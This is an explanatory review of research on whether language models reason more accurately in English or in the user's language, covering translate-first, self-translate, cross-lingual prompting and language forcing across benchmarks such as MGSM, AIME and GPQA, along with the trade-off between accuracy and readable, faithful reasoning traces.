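# Should language models reason in English or in the user's language?

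## What is being compared

Most large language models learn from more English text than text in any other language, but people also ask them questions in Swahili, Japanese and many other languages. When a question takes several steps to solve, the model may work through them in a different language from the one the question was asked in. Researchers mostly compare three arrangements. In the first, a human or machine translator turns the question into English before the model starts on it. In the second, the model reads the original question but reasons in English. In the third, it reads and reasons in the user's language. Reasoning in English has tended to give more correct answers, but users who can't read English can't check the reasoning.

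Researchers call this written-out working a *chain of thought*. One grade-school problem is to find how many rolls of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 rolls of blue and half as much white. A chain of thought for it can be as short as "half of 2 is 1, and 2 + 1 = 3". Developers train a *reasoning model* to write a far longer chain, often thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), before it answers. In this long chain, called the *reasoning trace*, the model tries different approaches, backtracks and checks earlier steps. In an example from *LYNX* (2025), a paper on cutting traces short, a reasoning model used 1,105 tokens on the robe problem and added 2 and 1 at least three times.

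Languages differ in how much training text they have. In the data for PaLM, a Google model from 2022, English made up 78% of the tokens, German 3.5%, Japanese 0.38%, Thai 0.04% and Swahili 0.005%. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) counts a language as high-resource if its share is above 0.1%, but classifications differ between papers. Thai is low-resource in *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong and colleagues, 2025) and mid-resource in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025). An average over "low-resource languages" may therefore include Thai or leave it out, which can change the result because models often do better in Thai than its share of the training text would suggest.

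### Three languages, three options

Yong and colleagues show a reasoning model working on the robe problem in Japanese. In a test like this, the experimenter can set three languages separately. The *question language* is the language of the problem as given to the model. The *instruction language* is the language of the surrounding prompt, which tells the model what to do with the problem. For example, "solve this step by step" can appear in English above a Japanese question. The *reasoning language* is the language in which the model writes its chain of thought. The final answer also has a language, though the answer to the robe problem is just the numeral 3.

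*Translate-first* changes both the question language and the reasoning language from Japanese to English. The instructions are normally in English too. The model sees only the translated question, so it cannot check the translation against the original. In one problem, the Japanese sentence has その半分, "half of that", where "that" is the amount of blue fibre. The English gloss printed beside the problem in the paper has "half of the white fiber". A model given only the gloss would have to guess what to halve.

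With *English reasoning*, the question stays in Japanese but the model reasons in English. In the published trace, the model copies the Japanese clause about the white fibre, translates it, works out that it refers back to the blue fibre, and arrives at 2 + 1 = 3. It also compares the clause with a slightly different Japanese wording that would have meant something else, which it could do only because it still had the original question.

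In *native-language reasoning*, the question and the working are both in Japanese. The model reaches 3 almost at once, then considers whether "half" could mean half a roll, which would make the total 2.5. It rereads the question, uses Japanese grammar to conclude that the phrase refers to the 2 rolls, and settles on 3 again.

Another combination appears in *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* Lim, Song and colleagues (2026) translate the question into English but have the model reason and answer in the user's language. They also vary the language of a short outline that the model writes first. Their results without the outline show how much the question's language can matter by itself. On grade-school problems with Swahili reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, got 16.0% right when the question was in Swahili and 63.1% when it was in English. (They scored only responses that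 were actually in Swahili, so the two figures may not cover the same problems.) A study that calls its method "translation" may therefore have changed the language of the question alone or of the reasoning as well, and its result is hard to interpret without knowing which.

### Loss in understanding and loss in reasoning

When a model does worse in Japanese than in English, it may have misread the question, or it may have read it correctly and then reasoned badly in Japanese. Barua and colleagues separate the two possibilities with a pair of subtractions:

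- Loss in understanding = accuracy on the English original − accuracy with English reasoning on the translated question.
- Loss in reasoning = accuracy with English reasoning − accuracy with native-language reasoning, both on the translated question.

Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems in English, 80% of the Japanese versions when it reasons in English, and 65% when it reasons in Japanese. The 25-point gap consists of 10 points lost in understanding and 15 in reasoning. Likewise, if the model solves the robe problem in English but answers 2.5 to the Japanese version after reasoning in English, it has failed to understand the Japanese. If it answers the Japanese version correctly, with 3, after reasoning in English but answers 2.5 after reasoning in Japanese, the failure counts as one of reasoning under this subtraction.

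That last case shows that the labels are only approximate. An answer of 2.5 comes from misreading "half", but it counts as lost reasoning if the model misreads the word only when it writes in Japanese. Loss in understanding also includes every mistake the test's translators made, since a model cannot correctly solve a garbled problem.

### The benchmarks

Both subtractions require the same problems in several languages. Four benchmarks (standard test sets) come up most often:

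- MGSM, short for Multilingual Grade School Math, consists of 250 English word problems of two to eight steps each, which professional translators put into ten other languages.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 harder problems from mathematics competitions, originally in English.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong high-school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
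- GPQA contains multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard even for people with access to a search engine.

All four began in English. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) point out in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that the standard way to test a model in many languages is to translate English tasks, often by machine. This makes comparison easy, but it also means that a "Japanese question" in these tests is usually an American question translated into Japanese. Translate-first probably benefits from this, since it returns the problem to its original language.

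### The 2022 results

Shi and colleagues created MGSM and used it to compare all three options. They tested PaLM, in its version with 540 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3. Neither was a reasoning model, and their chains of thought ran to a few sentences. Each prompt began with up to six worked examples that showed the model which format to follow. For translate-first, the researchers ran the questions through Google Translate. The average scores, in percent, were:

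| Model | Native-language reasoning | English reasoning | Translate-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | 48.1 | 51.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-3 | 26.4 | 31.6 | 45.6 |

These averages include English, for which the three options are the same. PaLM scored 62.4% in English and GPT-3 scored 53.6%. Across the ten other languages, PaLM averaged 46.7%, 50.1% and 54.2%, and GPT-3 averaged 23.7%, 29.2% and 44.8%.

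Applying the two subtractions to these older figures, PaLM lost about 12 points in understanding and 3 in reasoning, while GPT-3 lost about 24 and 5. So when chains of thought were short, most of the loss came from understanding the question, and it makes sense that translating the question first helped more than only switching the reasoning to English. In Swahili, GPT-3 scored 11.2% with native-language reasoning, 20.8% with English reasoning and 37.6% with translate-first.

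Even then, English reasoning did not score highest in every language. On Thai problems, PaLM scored 52.8% when it reasoned in Thai, 49.6% when it reasoned in English, and 50.8% when the problems were first translated into English. The larger gap is only eight of the test's 250 problems, which could be chance.

PaLM's average of 51.3% for English reasoning came from prompts whose worked examples had questions in the language being tested. When the researchers replaced these with English questions and kept the English solutions, the average fell to 34.7%. This drop of more than 16 points is much larger than the difference of about 3 points between native-language and English reasoning. Anyone who changes both the reasoning language and the prompt in an experiment can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

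### How much room MGSM has left

PaLM's 55% was the best average in 2022. The strongest models now solve nearly everything in MGSM, and much of the remaining gap between languages came from errors in the test. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French on the usual version. Some of the translations were wrong. The German version, for instance, changed a discount on every second glass to a discount on each additional glass. The script that extracted the models' answers also misread numbers in French notation, where 2.000 means two thousand. Better handling of number formats raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. The gap between French and English shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three problems.

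On the corrected version of MGSM, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored between 98% and 100% in every language, so the benchmark can no longer show whether one reasoning language is better than another for models like these. It can still show differences between languages for weaker models such as OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

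A score near the ceiling can also hide a difference that appears on slightly harder questions. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) contains variants of the MGSM problems with new names, new numbers and added irrelevant details. Qwen 3.5 27B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, scored 98.4% in English and 87.5% in Japanese on the original questions. With all three changes, it scored 88.9% and 68.5%, so the gap grew from about 11 points to about 20. The translation errors that Peter and colleagues found may account for part of the original gap, but they would not obviously explain why it grew.

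### What models do by default

A model's training usually determines which of the three options it follows, without anybody choosing the reasoning language. Skorobogat and colleagues examined the traces of six reasoning models with downloadable weights, all from 2025. Their two tests were a translated version of the 2024 AIME in 11 languages and INCLUDE, a set of multiple-choice questions about regional knowledge taken from local sources instead of translated from English.

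On the AIME problems, most of the models reasoned in English almost regardless of the question's language. For GPT-OSS-20B, between 93% and 100% of traces were in English, depending on the language, and the share for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was in the same range for most languages. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B reasoned almost entirely in English and gave its final answers to Swahili questions in Swahili only about half the time. The larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking also did most of its mathematics in English but always answered in the language of the question, so a user who saw only its answers could not tell that it had reasoned in English. Because models do so much of their reasoning in English, a published Swahili score in mathematics is often a score for English reasoning on Swahili questions.

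On INCLUDE, the GPT-OSS models, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-32B reasoned in English roughly 90% of the time or more. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reasoned in the language of the question every time, the opposite of what it had done in mathematics. It may use English for calculation and the local language for local facts, but the two tests also differ in format and in whether the questions are translations, and this comparison can't separate those effects. On both tests, MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reasoned in the question's language between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the language.

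## Putting the question into English first

Translate-first had the best average scores in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, but it relied on a second system, Google Translate. Translation systems are trained on large collections of sentences paired with their translations, which may not be in a language model's training data. The gain could therefore have come from Google Translate handling Swahili better than the model did, rather than from the model working better in English. In 2023, two groups of researchers had the language model itself translate the question into English.

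### Self-translate

*Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2023) introduced *self-translate*, in which the same model translates the text into English and then solves the task. The model first gets a prompt with four sentences and their English translations, followed by the text to translate. If a task has several parts, such as two sentences to compare, the model translates each part separately. It then gets a new prompt with only the English version and solves the task from that. The alternative was *direct inference*, in which the model solves the task from the original text without translating it.

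Etxaniz and colleagues tested both methods on two families of models from Meta. XGLM was trained on text in many languages, and LLaMA mostly on English. One of the five tasks was MGSM, and the other four were multiple-choice: picking the likelier cause or effect of an event, picking the right ending for a story, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

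Self-translate raised the average score of all seven models. The largest XGLM, with 7.5 billion parameters, went from 43.4% to 45.9%. (The paper's main table lists 45.7%, but the five task scores average 45.9%.) LLaMA 30B went from 43.1% to 46.6%. Neither model had outside help, so both must have had abilities they did not use when the text was not in English.

An external translator helped much more. With translations from NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, LLaMA 30B averaged 54.2%. This was a gain of 11.1 points, compared with 3.5 when it used its own translations. The gap between the two translators depended heavily on the language. On the story test, LLaMA scored 74.0% with its own translations from Spanish and 71.5% with NLLB's. For Swahili, it scored 67.0% with NLLB's translations and 48.9% with its own, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

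These averages provide little evidence about reasoning. In the four multiple-choice tasks, the model wrote no chain of thought, and the researchers checked which answer it rated most probable. Only MGSM involved written reasoning, and LLaMA 30B's score there rose only from 15.5% to 16.3%. XGLM 7.5B, which could solve almost none of the problems, fell from 0.8% to 0.1%.

LLaMA's small average gain on MGSM also combines large changes in both directions. Its score rose from 7.2% to 20.8% in Japanese but fell from 33.2% to 9.6% in Spanish. It scored 31.2% when NLLB translated the Spanish problems, so its own translations probably caused the drop. Its average over the nine languages other than Spanish rose from 13.6% to 17.0%.

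Self-translate, like other translate-first methods, changes the language of the question and instructions as well as the language of reasoning, so even a larger gain would not show that English is the better language to reason in. Where a task had no prompts in other languages, Etxaniz and colleagues produced them with Google Translate. They acknowledge that this was not ideal, and it may have hurt direct inference. The test sets were also human translations, which they warn can distort results for methods that use machine translation.

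### Cross-lingual-thought prompting

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Languages Are Created Equal in LLMs*, kept the original question in the prompt and asked the model to restate it in English as part of its answer. Their method, *cross-lingual-thought prompting*, uses a template of six instructions, all written in English. For the robe problem in Chinese, they are:

1. Act as an expert in arithmetic reasoning for Chinese.
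2. Here is the request (followed by the Chinese problem).
3. Retell the request in English.
4. Work towards a number as the answer.
5. Answer the request step by step.
6. Give the result after the word "Answer".

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 restated the problem in English, including the phrase "half of that amount of white fiber fabric". It then halved 2, added the result to 2 and answered 3. This is a form of English reasoning, not the translate-first method, because the Chinese text remains available to the model throughout.

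The main test used prompts without worked examples. On MGSM, gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model from OpenAI, averaged 23.3% with a basic prompt, 45.5% with an added instruction to think step by step, and 70.0% with the full template of six instructions. The older text-davinci-003 averaged 12.5%, 25.7% and 23.9%, so it did slightly better with the one added instruction than with the full template.

Most of gpt-3.5-turbo's gain of almost 47 points probably had little to do with translation, because the template helped even more when the problems were already in English. Accuracy on the English problems rose from 32.0% to 84.4%, while the average for the other ten languages rose from 22.5% to 68.6%. The template made the model write out its working, whereas with the basic prompt it answered the robe problem without any. When Huang and colleagues added five examples to both prompts, the difference shrank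 to 9.5 points (63.0% against 72.5%).

They also removed some of the instructions one at a time. Without the instruction to restate the question in English, gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 75.6% in German and from 72.6% to 62.0% in Chinese. Both drops were larger than those from removing the expert role or the step-by-step instruction. The Chinese result is fairly good evidence that the restatement helped. The German result is weaker evidence, because changing "retell" to "translate" lowered the score by 3.4 points, almost as much as removing the instruction. The remaining instructions were still in English and the model could still reason in English, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of the reasoning language.

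Restating a question in English can also make answers worse. When gpt-3.5-turbo judged whether two sentences meant the same thing, the template lowered its score from 65.5% to 63.6%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes changed the meaning of the sentences when it put them into English.

The study's biggest gap is its lack of a native-language baseline. Huang and colleagues left it out, citing earlier research on prompts, so their results can't show whether gpt-3.5-turbo would have done as well by reasoning step by step in Chinese. Their comparison with translate-first is also unfair, because the 27.1% result came from combining Google's translations with the basic prompt, which did not ask for step-by-step working.

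### Adding the missing baseline

In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested native-language reasoning alongside the other methods. They used a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, gave it no worked examples, and always asked for step-by-step working. The table shows the model's average MGSM scores, in percent. The high-resource languages are German, Russian, French, Chinese, Spanish and Japanese, and the low-resource ones are Swahili, Thai, Bengali and Telugu.

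| Method | High-resource | Low-resource | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-language reasoning | 65.1 | 27.1 | 49.9 |
| English reasoning | 70.5 | 47.1 | 61.1 |
| Cross-lingual-thought prompting | 70.4 | 50.1 | 62.3 |
| Self-translate | 75.9 | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| Google Translate first | 74.7 | 72.7 | 73.9 |

Asking the model to think step by step in English gained 11 points over native-language reasoning, and the six-part template added only about one more. Self-translate did 8 points better than the template, although gpt-3.5-turbo did its own translating in both. Perhaps it helps to separate translating from solving. In self-translate, the model first translates the question without answering it, then receives a second prompt containing only the English problem.

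The model's own translations worked about as well as Google's in high-resource languages, but much worse in languages the model understood poorly. In Telugu, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 10.0% when reasoning in Telugu, 26.0% when reasoning in English, 42.8% with its own translations and 67.2% with Google's. Meta's Llama-2-70B, which was weaker in these languages, averaged 34.6% over all ten languages with its own translations and 53.3% with Google's.

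Translating the question first requires a good translator, though. When Liu and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB-200, gpt-3.5-turbo's average score dropped to 61.0%, the same as when it read the original question and reasoned in English.

English also gave no advantage to one model with strong Chinese. On the Chinese problems, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B scored 83.2% when it reasoned in Chinese and 81.6% with either English reasoning or Google Translate. The difference is only four problems, but translation had raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score on the Chinese problems by about 9 points. Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, is also optimised for Chinese but still did better in English, scoring 65.2% with Chinese reasoning, 70.0% with English reasoning and 71.2% with Google Translate.

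Translate-first can no longer add much on MGSM for the strongest models, which already solve nearly all of it in every language.

### When the original question works better

Outside mathematics, some models did better with the original text by 2024. In *Breaking the Language Barrier*, Intrator, Halfon and colleagues (2024) compared giving PaLM 2, the successor to the PaLM model from the 2022 tests, the original text with translating it into English first. They used six benchmarks of reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and summarising, and Google Translate did nearly all the translating. The larger version of PaLM 2 did better with the original text in 94 of 108 languages. Translation was consistently better in seven: Bambara, Cusco-Collao Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga. All seven are low-resource, but the model did better without translation in more than 85%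 of the 60 low-resource languages in the study.

For many of the 108 languages, this conclusion comes from a single test. Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages, covered 104 of the languages, and no other benchmark covered more than 42. On Belebele, the larger PaLM 2 averaged 88.4% with the original text and 84.3% with the English translation. The smaller version's averages were closer, at 77.8% and 76.7%, but it still scored higher with the original text in 74% of the languages.

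The kind of task probably explains part of the contrast with MGSM. An arithmetic problem can still be solved after a clumsy translation if the numbers and the relations between them are right, but a question about a passage can depend on the passage's exact wording. Translating first has a further disadvantage for summaries, because the English output has to be translated back into the original language. Intrator and colleagues allowed for this by also scoring everything in English, and direct inference still produced better summaries.

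But the model matters as well. On the cause-and-effect test, which both groups used, Liu and colleagues found that gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 84.5% on Google's translations and at most 79.3% on the original questions, whichever prompt they tried. The larger PaLM 2 did better on the originals, scoring 93.4% compared with 89.6% on translations. The two studies used different prompts and translations, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the task alone can't explain the opposite results.

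Liu and colleagues found a similar split in real ChatGPT requests. They had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 10. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the original request got the higher score more often in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, while the results for low-resource languages were mixed. For Llama-2-70B, translating the request into English and the response back did better in every language.

Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, tested whether models could recall facts. They took 1,000 to 1,500 multiple-choice questions per language from Chinese, Korean and Arabic test sets and gave them to four models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small 24B. Many of the questions were about local culture. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini scored about 5 to 10 points lower when the questions were translated into English, depending on the language.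 Llama and Mistral also did worse on the translated Chinese and Korean questions, but scored 4 to 5 points higher on the translated Arabic ones.

In another condition, Kang and Kim left the questions in their original language and added the instruction "Think in English". Accuracy fell for every model in every language, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. At least for Llama, some of the drop may come from adding any instruction about which language to think in, since on the Chinese questions it lost 0.2 points when told to think in English and about 1.4 when told to think in Chinese. But telling Gemini to "Think in Chinese" recovered about 3 of the 10 points it had lost on the English translations of the Chinese questions.

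It is unclear how much "Think in English" changed the language the models reasoned in. They mostly responded in the language of the question, and Kang and Kim deliberately did not ask for step-by-step working because they were studying recall rather than reasoning. A loss of a point or two under these conditions is not good evidence that writing out a chain of thought in English makes a model worse at recalling facts.

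## Forcing a model to reason in the user's language

Reasoning models often keep thinking in English when asked to think in Japanese, because many of them learned from English examples to write long reasoning traces. *Language forcing* means making a model reason in a chosen language, either with strong instructions or by writing the first words of its trace. This lets researchers compare English and native-language reasoning in a model that would otherwise reason only in English.

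### What a model learns from English traces

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* studies the s1 models, which are Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models further trained on 1,000 English reasoning traces about mathematics and science. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Before this training, the Qwen2.5 models answered MGSM questions in the language of the question, but afterwards they answered mainly in English.

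The English training still improved their results in other languages. Across all 11 languages of MGSM, s1-14B averaged 81.0%, compared with 70.9% for the Qwen2.5 model it was built on. Its Swahili score rose from 40.4% to 57.2%. When Yong and colleagues raised the limit on reasoning length from 500 to 8,000 tokens, s1-14B gained 9.4 points on the non-English problems, the largest gain for any model size. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained only 1.8 points.

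At least 92.5% of the sentences in the traces for Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese questions were entirely in English. In most of the others, the model quoted a phrase in the original language and then worked out its meaning in English, as in the trace for the robe problem. The models probably learned this in training, since 68.3% of the English training traces also contain quoted phrases followed by reasoning about them. Quoting helps explain how a model can reason in English and still follow a question written in Japanese.

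### Four ways to force the language

Yong and colleagues tried four methods on MGSM:

- Translated "Wait": the model finishes reasoning in English, and the researchers add the word "Wait" in the target language so that it carries on in that language.
- Opening words: the trace starts with "Okay, let me try to figure this out" in the target language. The researchers also add the translated "Wait" at the end.
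- System prompt: a standing instruction, written in the target language, tells the model to think and answer only in that language.
- Combined: all of these at once.

The table gives the results, in percent, for s1-14B when it had to reason in the language of the question. *Language compliance* is the share of the reasoning in the requested language. The high-resource group includes English, and the low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

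| Method | Accuracy, high-resource | Accuracy, low-resource | Compliance, high-resource | Compliance, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reasoning | 90.3 | 73.9 | – | – |
| Translated "Wait" | 90.6 | 75.2 | 26.5 | 0.3 |
| System prompt | 89.5 | 73.8 | 53.0 | 4.6 |
| Opening words | 90.7 | 66.9 | 99.6 | 89.2 |
| Combined | 89.0 | 65.4 | 99.9 | 93.1 |

The two methods kept accuracy up in low-resource languages because they hardly changed the language the model reasoned in. With the translated "Wait", almost every low-resource trace was still in English, so 75.2% is effectively a score for English reasoning.

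The combined method lowered accuracy by 1.3 points in high-resource languages, but this may be mostly chance. On English questions, the method is identical to the English baseline, yet s1-14B's scores in the two runs differed by 1.2 points (94.4% and 93.2%). The 8.5-point loss in low-resource languages is harder to attribute to chance, but two-thirds of it came from Swahili, where accuracy fell from 59.6% to 36.8%. Bengali and Telugu each lost 5.6 points, and Thai lost nothing. The average loss in these four languages was only slightly smaller with a larger model, falling from 9.2 points for s1-7B to 7.4 for s1-32B.

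### Mixing question and reasoning languages

Yong and colleagues then used the combined method to test s1-14B on every pairing of 11 question languages with 11 reasoning languages. Here is the part of the grid for English and Swahili, in percent:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| English question | 94.4 | 84.0 |
| Swahili question | 59.6 | 44.4 |

The model scored 84.0% when it reasoned in Swahili about English questions but 59.6% when it reasoned in English about Swahili questions, so its main weakness was reading Swahili. With the reasoning kept in English, switching the questions from English to Swahili lowered the score from 94.4% to 59.6%, a loss in understanding of about 35 points. Switching the reasoning to Swahili as well lowered it another 15 points, to 44.4%. This second loss is uncertain because the paper's comparison of forcing methods reports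 36.8% instead of 44.4%, which would make the loss 23 points. Some reasoning traces for English questions may also have slipped back into English, in which case the 84.0% overstates how well the model reasons in Swahili.

The question's language also affects accuracy when the model reasons in other languages. When s1-14B reasoned in French, it scored 55.6% on the Swahili questions and 88.0% on the French ones.

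English was the best reasoning language on average, at 84.4%, but French was close behind at 83.7%. English came first, or tied for first, for only four question languages: Bengali, Spanish, Swahili and Telugu. On Japanese questions, the model scored 82.0% reasoning in Japanese, 83.6% in English and 85.6% in either French or Thai. It did best on English questions when it reasoned in Chinese.

These wins over English are small. The largest is 2.4 points, or six problems. The highest of 11 similar scores is often partly due to luck, so the grid doesn't show that a model should think about Japanese questions in Thai. It suggests that English has little advantage over other high-resource languages on problems this easy, even for a model that learned to reason from English traces.

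### The cost in tokens

Reasoning in Swahili also takes longer. Averaged over all the question languages, s1-14B used 4,151 tokens when it reasoned in Swahili, 2,108 in English and 1,466 in French. Since the model generates one token at a time, a Swahili trace takes roughly twice as much computation as an English one.

Yong and colleagues attribute this mainly to how models divide text into tokens. A sentence in a low-resource language usually breaks into more tokens than the same sentence in English. That can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning in Spanish took 2,960 tokens, twice as many as in French. Models also seem to produce longer traces when they have difficulty understanding the question. When s1-14B reasoned in English, it used 1,467 tokens on English questions and 2,955 on the same questions in Swahili.

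The extra length may account for some of the wrong answers. Under the combined method, s1-7B's output on Swahili questions averaged 7,393 tokens, and its traces had a limit of 8,000. Many traces probably reached that limit before the model had finished.

### Harder problems

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested forcing on AIME and GPQA as well as MGSM. They began the trace with the sentence "By request, I will start thinking in [language]", written in the target language. A language model picks each token to fit the text before it, so a trace that begins in Thai will probably continue in Thai.

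They compared this with a prompt that simply told the model which language to think in. One of their models was Distilled-R1-32B, a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On AIME problems it often ignored the prompt. When told to think in French it nearly always thought in English, and when told to think in Japanese it usually thought in Chinese. The opening sentence almost eliminated the problem, as these figures for Distilled-R1-32B show (in percent):

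| Benchmark | Compliance, prompt only | Compliance, opening sentence | Accuracy, prompt only | Accuracy, opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |

On AIME, the model gave a third fewer correct answers. The averages appear to cover every pairing of question and reasoning language, including ones few users would ask for, such as a Russian question with Thai reasoning. The drop therefore doesn't exactly measure the effect of reasoning in the user's language.

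Qi and colleagues also tried a small amount of training. They took mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, had GPT-4o-mini translate them into Japanese, Thai and Telugu, and trained a separate copy of Distilled-R1-7B on each language. After only 100 examples, compliance was close to 100% in Thai and Telugu and about 80% in Japanese, but accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. Training on 250 examples recovered little of the lost accuracy.

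In one of these results, training on 250 Japanese examples lowered the model's GPQA score from 27.4% to 9.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer, which looks like more than a loss of reasoning ability. When the researchers averaged its weights with those of the original model, the score recovered to 21.6%. The averaged model also scored 50.5% on MGSM, almost the same as the original's 50.7%, with somewhat more of its reasoning in Japanese. We can't assume that much larger training runs would have the same effect, because 100 translated examples can teach a model which language to use without teaching it to reason well in that language.

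### Does difficulty explain the different results?

Forcing s1-14B to reason in the user's language barely reduced its accuracy in high-resource languages, but Distilled-R1-32B lost a third of its correct answers on AIME when forced to do the same. The obvious explanation is that AIME is harder. A model can manage the few steps of a grade-school problem in many languages, but a competition problem needs a long argument, which leaves more room for error.

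Qi and colleagues' results partly fit this. Five of their six models lost more accuracy on AIME than on MGSM. The exception was the smallest model, which could solve hardly any AIME problems to begin with.

But forcing also changed the language of many more AIME traces. On MGSM, Distilled-R1-32B already used the requested language 94% of the time, so forcing could change few traces. For Skywork-OR1-32B, another of the models, forcing raised compliance by 15.5 points on MGSM and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. On AIME, compliance rose by 62.9 points and accuracy fell by 15.2. The accuracy loss per trace that changed language was about the same on both benchmarks, although the model had fewer correct answers to lose on AIME.

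Difficulty probably matters, but a fair test would compare traces entirely in English with traces entirely in the user's language on both easy and hard problems. Yong and colleagues made that comparison only on the easy ones. The models also differ. DeepSeek trained the Distilled-R1 models on 800,000 English and Chinese examples, which Yong and colleagues suspect made them forget other languages. Distilled-R1-32B scored 14.4% on the Telugu version of MGSM, while the smaller s1-14B scored 58.0%.

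Forcing doesn't always lower accuracy. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used almost the same opening sentence on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions in 15 languages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had also trained on R1's output averaged about 69% accuracy with an instruction and 71% with the opening sentence. In Spanish, compliance rose from 9% to 78% and accuracy from 68% to 79%, but in Yoruba, accuracy fell from 40% to 36%.

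### Is a readable trace worth the cost?

Qi and colleagues argue that the language of the trace matters as much as accuracy, because users can check only what they can read. In the robe problem, someone who reads Japanese could see the model go back and forth between 3 rolls and 2.5, and could tell it what "half" referred to.

This argument assumes that the trace contributed to the answer, but a model can write plausible steps that had little effect on its result. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness by altering traces and checking whether the answers changed.

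In one experiment, researchers swapped a model's reasoning traces between languages. Distilled-R1-14B solved 38% of the Telugu MGSM problems with its own Telugu traces, but 87% with the traces it had written for the Chinese versions. With the Telugu traces, its score on the Chinese problems fell from 87% to 40%. The answers depended on the traces, and the Telugu traces were much worse than the Chinese ones.

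In another experiment, researchers changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning trace. Distilled-R1-32B gave the wrong number as its answer 12% of the time in English and between 40% and 61% of the time in the other ten languages. Its non-English traces therefore had more influence on its answers, which helps a user who wants to check them. This doesn't hold for every model: Qwen3-32B copied the wrong number only 2% of the time in both English and Japanese. It may have worked out the right answer from the earlier steps, or it may have seen the problems in training.

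Copying a number from the last line of the reasoning is also weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful. It shows that the model used its stated conclusion, but the earlier steps could still poorly reflect how the model reached it.

For a Swahili speaker, the choice is between an English trace that is more likely to be right and a Swahili trace that they can check. Reasoning in the user's language is worth the loss of accuracy if users catch enough of the additional errors, but neither Qi and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested whether they do. Another option is to let the model reason in English and translate the trace afterwards. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but translation tends to be least reliable in the languages where forcing the model to reason in them reduces accuracy the most.

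### Newer models

The gap is much smaller in some stronger models. *MGSM-Pro* compares two English prompts that differ only in whether they ask for step-by-step reasoning in English or in the problem's language. On the original MGSM questions, DeepSeek V3 averaged 80.5% with English reasoning and 79.1% with native-language reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 85.4% and 85.1%. Rewording the prompt alone can change scores by as much. On the English problems, where both prompts ask for English reasoning, the two scores differed by 0.8 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for Gemini.

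A larger test did show a gap in some languages. It used five new sets of numbers for each problem, giving 1,240 questions per language, enough to detect small differences. On questions in Swahili, Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba, both models did significantly better when they reasoned in English, by between 1.9 and 3.8 points. In Twi, the hardest language for both models, there was no significant difference.

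DeepSeek V3 and Gemini lost 2 to 4 points in Swahili, far fewer than the 15 or more that s1-14B lost. One likely reason is that they are better models. Another is that both wrote only a short chain of thought, because DeepSeek V3 is not a reasoning model and the researchers switched off Gemini's thinking mode. The result doesn't show that either model could write a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens in Swahili without losing more points.

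*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 12 Southeast Asian languages, using MGSM and science questions from Indonesian exams, with professional translations. On MGSM, Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost equally well with English and native-language reasoning, even in low-resource languages such as Khmer and Lao. Weaker open models, including SEA-LION-v4, a model adapted for Southeast Asian languages, gained more from reasoning in English, especially on the science questions.

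This experiment can't isolate the effect of the reasoning language, because Han and colleagues translated the whole prompt for the native-language condition. A model that did worse in Lao may have reasoned badly in Lao or misunderstood the Lao instructions. In their main tests, they kept the instructions in English and asked for reasoning in the language of the problem. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2% on English MGSM problems and averaged 96.4% across eight low-resource languages. The open model Gemma 3 27B dropped from 96.0% to 83.6%.

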